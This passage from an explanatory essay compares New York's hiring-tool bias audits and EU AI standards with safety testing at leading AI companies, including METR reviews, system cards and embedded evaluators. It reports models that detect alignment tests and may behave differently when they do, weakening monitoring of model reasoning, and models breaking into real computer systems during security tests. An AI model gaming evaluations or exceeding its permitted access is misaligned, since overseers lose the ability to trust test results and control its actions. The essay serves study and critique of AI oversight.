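Local Law 144 also sets no pass mark, so the compulsory audit doesn't serve as a release gate. An employer whose tool has an impact ratio of 0.3 can publish the figure and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although it might be breaking others. The audit doesn't have to cover age or disability, or test whether high scorers are any better at the job.

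### Eighteen audits among 391 employers

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues tested how visible the audits were by having 155 student investigators look at 391 employers as a job applicant might. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, fewer than 5%, and notices about the use of a tool from 13.

The study could not establish whether the other 373 were breaking the law. Some may not have used automated tools. Others may have used them but decided that the law did not apply, for example because a recruiter had the final say. An outsider cannot tell these cases from violations. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", and it makes the law very hard for the public to police.

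Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. Most hiring tools may treat groups fairly evenly, but an employer with a poor result also has an obvious reason to avoid publishing evidence of possible discrimination on its own website. It could stop using the tool or decide that the law doesn't cover it. Stopping would be a success for the law and deciding it doesn't apply would be a failure, but the published reports don't show which one employers chose.

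For another 2024 study, *Auditing Work*, Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners who worked with the law. They concluded that lobbying had narrowed the definition of a hiring tool so far that most companies considered themselves exempt. Engineers would easily recognise the calculation the law required, but auditors struggled to get the data they needed from employers and software vendors. People also disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor.

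### What the Comptroller found

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection is responsible for enforcing Local Law 144. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a report criticizing the department's enforcement.

The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two about hiring tools, perhaps partly because complaining was difficult. When the Comptroller's auditors made test calls to the city's helpline about such tools, 75% did not reach the right place. Even with a perfect helpline, few people would complain, because applicants rarely know that software rejected them, let alone what its impact ratio was.

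The department had also reviewed 32 companies itself and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The auditors faced the same uncertainty about which tools the law covers, so some of these may not be violations. Still, the law's wording alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

### Weak procedure or weak enforcement?

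If New York had hired enough inspectors to visit every employer in the city, they could have found missing notices and out-of-date audits, and the helpline would have mattered much less. They could also have asked recruiters how they used a tool, instead of accepting the employer's word that a human made the decision.

Those inspectors still could not have made an employer replace a tool with an impact ratio of 0.3, or investigate why so few women reached the top 50. They also could not have demanded an audit from an employer that the narrow definition actually exempted. Only a change in the rules would correct these faults in the procedure. But better rules would not have helped much if nobody checked whether employers were following them.

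The New York figures are therefore weaker evidence against procedures than they seem. They show only whether employers would publish a measurement. The law didn't require anyone to set a fairness requirement, examine hazards during development, or justify releasing a system that did badly, all of which Morley and colleagues or the safety engineers would want. But the figures do suggest that making a procedure compulsory isn't enough to get it done. None of the three investigations measured whether hiring became fairer, so New York provides no evidence on whether the law had that effect.

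### A mandate for engineers

The best argument for making these procedures mandatory is that many engineers already want to do this work but lack the authority. Ethics staff told Ahlawat and colleagues that a lawyer's word could win them an argument they would otherwise have lost. CEN-CENELEC's draft requires top managers to make sure that the quality management system has the resources it needs, including time. An engineer who wants another week to validate a screener could cite that requirement, which is a stronger argument than the company's values a few days before launch.

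The penalties differ greatly too. A first violation in New York costs an employer up to $500 and later ones up to $1,500 each, although violations can add up daily. Under the AI Act, a provider that neglects its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. A manager deciding whether to delay a launch would probably treat these sums differently.

But the effect of a mandate depends on how likely someone is to check compliance. European regulators will depend heavily on providers' own assessments, and the law will initially presume that a provider claiming to follow EN 18286 complies with the requirements the standard covers. If the authorities wait for complaints, as New York did, they will probably hear little from the people these systems reject.

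### Only what an auditor can check

Requiring these procedures could also narrow what companies mean by ethics. If quality means meeting legal requirements, a harm that breaks no law is not a defect. The company that replaced twenty recruiters with a screener might owe them something, but failing to provide it would not count as a defect in the screener. The draft also says that the system's documentation should suit "an audience of auditors", which may encourage staff to write for auditors rather than think about applicants. In New York, an employer can satisfy the bias audit without considering older or disabled candidates.

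The European draft leaves more room for judgement than this criticism implies. Its definition of harm includes psychological and societal harm, and it does not require severity to be a number. Companies may use verifiable measures other than numerical limits to decide whether a test has succeeded. An auditor could check, for instance, that the hiring company consulted workers' representatives and changed something as a result. Checking whether the company had listened to them properly would be much harder. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that the consumer organisation ANEC contributed to the standard from the beginning and argued for clear requirements to strengthen consumer protection.

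The EU's AI Act also bans some uses outright, so a provider can't make them acceptable by documenting them well. The Digital Omnibus added a ban on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, which took effect on 2 December 2026. These bans partly address the objection that safety methods take a product's purpose for granted, because the law can rule out a purpose before engineers start a hazard analysis. However, they cover only purposes that lawmakers have thought of and agreed to ban.

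For everything else, the people who write the standards have a large say in what companies will check. They come from industry, academia and civil society, but they settle questions about fundamental rights in little-known technical committees. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make that work more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

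## What does testing at the leading AI companies show about the model ethics is asked to copy?

Morley and colleagues wanted ethics to look more like safety testing because engineers already know what that is. Aircraft and medical device makers have decades of practice at it. The companies that build the most capable AI models are still working out how to do it, and outside reviewers have found serious gaps in their work.

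### What a system card measures

When AI companies release a major new model, they usually publish a system card that describes how they tested it and what they found. These cards commonly cover three ethical issues, each with a fairly standard kind of test.

| Matter | A common test | What a good score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Count how many dangerous requests the model refuses, and how many legitimate ones it refuses by mistake | Where the line between them should be |
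| Bias | Describe two people without revealing which of them did something, and count how often the model picks the one a stereotype suggests | Whether the model is fair in longer tasks, such as screening job applications |
| Honesty | Ask factual questions and count right answers, wrong answers and admissions of not knowing | Whether the model misleads people on questions with no agreed answer |

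The bias test needs questions the model can answer as well as questions it can't. Suppose that in a story, two people, aged 25 and 60, took a computer test and one of them struggled. If a tester asks who struggled, the model should reply that it can't tell from the story. A model that always gave this reply would get a perfect score if every question were like this, so testers add a version that names the person who struggled and check that the model answers correctly.

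An engineer could rerun these tests after every change, like any regression test, but the tests are much narrower than the principles behind them. A model could answer every story about the computer test correctly and still mark down older applicants when the hiring company used it to screen them.

System cards have no comparable score for how a model will affect people's jobs, or for whether it will concentrate power in the hands of whoever controls it. A benchmark (a standard set of tasks) can show that a model does a recruiter's work well, but not how the model will affect recruiters' jobs. A system card is also not a good place to ask whether the company should build the model, because the company has already built it by the time the card comes out.

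The outside testing in a card can be narrow too. The card for Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.1 includes a summary by METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI. METR (2026) assessed how well the model could do AI research, not how it treated people. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR ran a few tests of its own over ten working days, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

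Anthropic also assesses its models as a group in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. The report covers catastrophic risks: misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend; AI that automates AI research; and chemical and biological weapons. It does not cover misleading information or mass job losses. That scope is reasonable for a report on catastrophes, but it leaves out harms like the job losses of the twenty recruiters whom the screener replaced.

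### From "ethics" to "safety" at OpenAI

In its public writing, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, seems to use "safety" for much of what other people call ethics. In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) examined 424 articles that OpenAI published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025. Only 16 contained "ethics" or a related word, and 11 of those used it just once. The article that used it most announced a new chief compliance officer whose former job title at Uber included it.

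In 2024 the articles mentioned "safe" or "safety" 687 times and "ethics" seven times. Only seven of the 52 research articles OpenAI had filed under "Ethics & Safety" used the word "ethics" in the text. The word was more common in the company's research publications, where 31 of 180 contained some form of it. Two of the three publications that used it most had co-authors from outside OpenAI.

The phrases around "safety" changed as well. In 2019, many were about Safety Gym, a set of technical benchmarks. Articles from 2020 to 2022 added phrases about safety incidents and rewards for reporting problems, and by mid-2025 phrases such as "safety check" and "safety testing" were prominent. Wilfley and colleagues conclude that "safety" had come to signal compliance, governance and evaluation more than ethics, and they call the overall pattern ethics washing.

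Word counts are weak evidence for that charge. The same articles used "policy" 143 times in 2017, mostly in a technical sense from one branch of machine learning, where a policy is the rule a program uses to choose its actions. A company can also reduce bias in its models without calling the work ethics, and the study did not examine what OpenAI's staff built.

Wilfley and colleagues think that talking about safety and alignment helped OpenAI win support from technical teams, investors and partners, but drew attention away from justice and wider social effects. Morley and colleagues had hoped a more familiar vocabulary would win support in roughly this way, but they did not predict the loss of attention to other concerns. Wilfley and colleagues inferred these effects from documents, so it would take interviews with OpenAI's engineers to find out whether the change of words affected how they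 worked.

### METR's doubts about Anthropic's argument

In its August report, Anthropic argues that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models is low. It presents the argument much like a safety engineer's assurance case, with numbered claims and evidence for each. One claim is that its models are very unlikely to have a severe, pervasive form of misalignment that Anthropic has missed. Four narrower claims support it, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, how Anthropic trained the current models, and tests of how those models behave. In each of the four, Anthropic concludes only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

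Several modest checks can add up to a strong one if they fail for different reasons. Suppose two checks each miss a problem one time in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it only one time in a hundred. But if both miss it because the model behaves well whenever it notices a test, both will still miss it one time in ten, and the second check adds nothing.

That October, three METR researchers examined the argument. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.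 Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A finding that an AI model is low risk may not last long if it depends on the model's limited ability, because AI companies release more capable models several times a year. Similarly, a car that can't go faster than a bicycle may be safe with poor brakes, but only until its maker fits a bigger engine.

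The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or cut parts of it, though it made no cuts.

Other METR evaluations have run into problems with the tests themselves and with thresholds. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, but they were not hard enough to establish an upper limit on what the model could do. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that automates research.

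Safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. Anthropic disclosed that it took eleven months to notice a gap in one of its classifiers, the software that screens for dangerous content, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), ai.rud.is's commentary on the company's report.

The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra thinks it is too early to talk of "auditing" AI companies. An accountant can audit a company because there are agreed rules for what counts as profit. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might undermine human control, and that companies don't make standardised safety claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. Companies do report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on them. AI ethics has part of the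 same problem, because researchers define fairness in conflicting ways.

### When a model notices the test

A pressure valve works the same way whether or not it is being inspected. Volkswagen's cars behaved differently during emissions tests, but only because engineers had programmed them to cheat. A language model can infer that it is probably being tested, for example from unrealistic data, even if nobody intended it to.

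The AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. OpenAI has also found that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

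A model can suspect that it is being tested without behaving better because of it. It might also suspect a test when talking to an ordinary customer, in which case its test results could be a good guide to how it treats customers. Testers have to find out how much the suspicion changes the model's behavior, and in which direction.

If suspecting a test does change the model's behaviour, a larger test won't help. Suppose the hiring company's chatbot gives a harmful answer in 1 in 100 real conversations, but in only 1 in 1,000 when it suspects a test. The company would use its test results to predict about 100 harmful answers in a year of 100,000 conversations, but it would get about 1,000. Asking ten times as many test questions would only measure the chatbot's test behaviour more precisely.

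Companies can make their tests more realistic, or watch the model in real use. METR (2026) relied partly on real use when it reviewed Anthropic's assessment of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but saw a risk that the model's awareness of being tested had weakened the results. It said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. Safety engineers also accept a good record in use as evidence, but a company can get that record only after taking the risk of releasing the model.

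Companies often monitor a model in use by having another AI system read the model's actions and the reasoning it writes out as it plans them. The AI Security Institute found that several of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening.

### Assessors inside the company

For years, outside testers mostly saw a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is not enough. First, a company may use a model internally long before releasing it, so harm can happen before the test. Second, much of the risk depends on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model and how staff respond to a warning. Third, models can notice when they are being tested. Apollo Research, whose business is evaluating AI models, wants outside assessors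 to work inside the companies with the same access as employees.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both begun to embed outside evaluators. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a METR team had started to receive "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees had moved into Anthropic's offices. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors.

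The public can read the scope of three projects in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Assessor and company | Size of project | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks | How much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research |
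| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models try to subvert their own alignment or controls, or those of later models |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | How well OpenAI's alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation |

The companies keep some control over what the public learns. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports (see also Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*), but it can remove confidential information from them. METR's first assessment under these terms was *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could help rival developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it had the right to tell readers that Anthropic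 had made cuts and whether its findings depended on the removed material.

OpenAI can also redact confidential information and ask its assessors to delay publication. Apollo Research negotiated the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot seemed much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the programme fell short of the promise.

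There are stronger doubts about whether assessors like these are independent. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment apart from free use of its models. But METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that the law would probably bar accountants with such ties from auditing a company's books. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has.

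Even so, having to show records to an outsider has already exposed a problem. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real computer systems in three incidents during security tests. A contractor's test environment, meant to be a closed simulation, was connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 records for such cases. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff then found records the search had missed while they were gathering material for METR, the outside reviewer, and these contained a fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million records and found no others as serious. Preparing for the review exposed the fourth incident without METR having to discover or stop anything.

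### What ethics could take from this

An ethics assessor with similar access could see problems that don't show up in a published audit, such as the gaps among top-scoring applicants that New York's bias audits can miss. An assessor inside the hiring company could check each month who was getting interviews and ask about any gap. If the company refused to let the assessor publish the figures, the assessor could at least report the refusal.

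METR (2026) now thinks that reviewing a whole company regularly is much more promising than assessing one model at its release, at least for risks from misalignment. This suits ethics well, because only a review of the company's conduct, which Ethics as a Service also includes, could cover what happened to the recruiters.

Many ethical harms are easier to measure than catastrophic risks because they are common enough to count. AI companies can't wait for catastrophes to happen in order to measure them, so they have to rely on tests that a model may recognise. The hiring company can measure its selection ratio on thousands of real applicants, so the result doesn't depend on whether the screener can recognise a test. This helps only with harms that leave a record, and any mistake still harms the people in the first sample.

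But ethics assessments that copied this testing would also have its weaknesses. The published embedded projects examine research speed, alignment and the quality of alignment tests. None of them covers bias, jobs or whether a product should exist, and ethics assessors might never examine those questions either if a company had to approve their scope. The company could also redact their evidence, since it can call its hiring data confidential as easily as its training methods.

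The biggest difference from the proposal by Morley and colleagues is that their board could have a system shut down. METR can publish its disagreement with Anthropic, but Anthropic decides whether to release the model. An ethics team that copied this arrangement would have better evidence and could disagree publicly, but it would still have to persuade managers like those who overruled the ethics staff in *Minimum Viable Ethics*.
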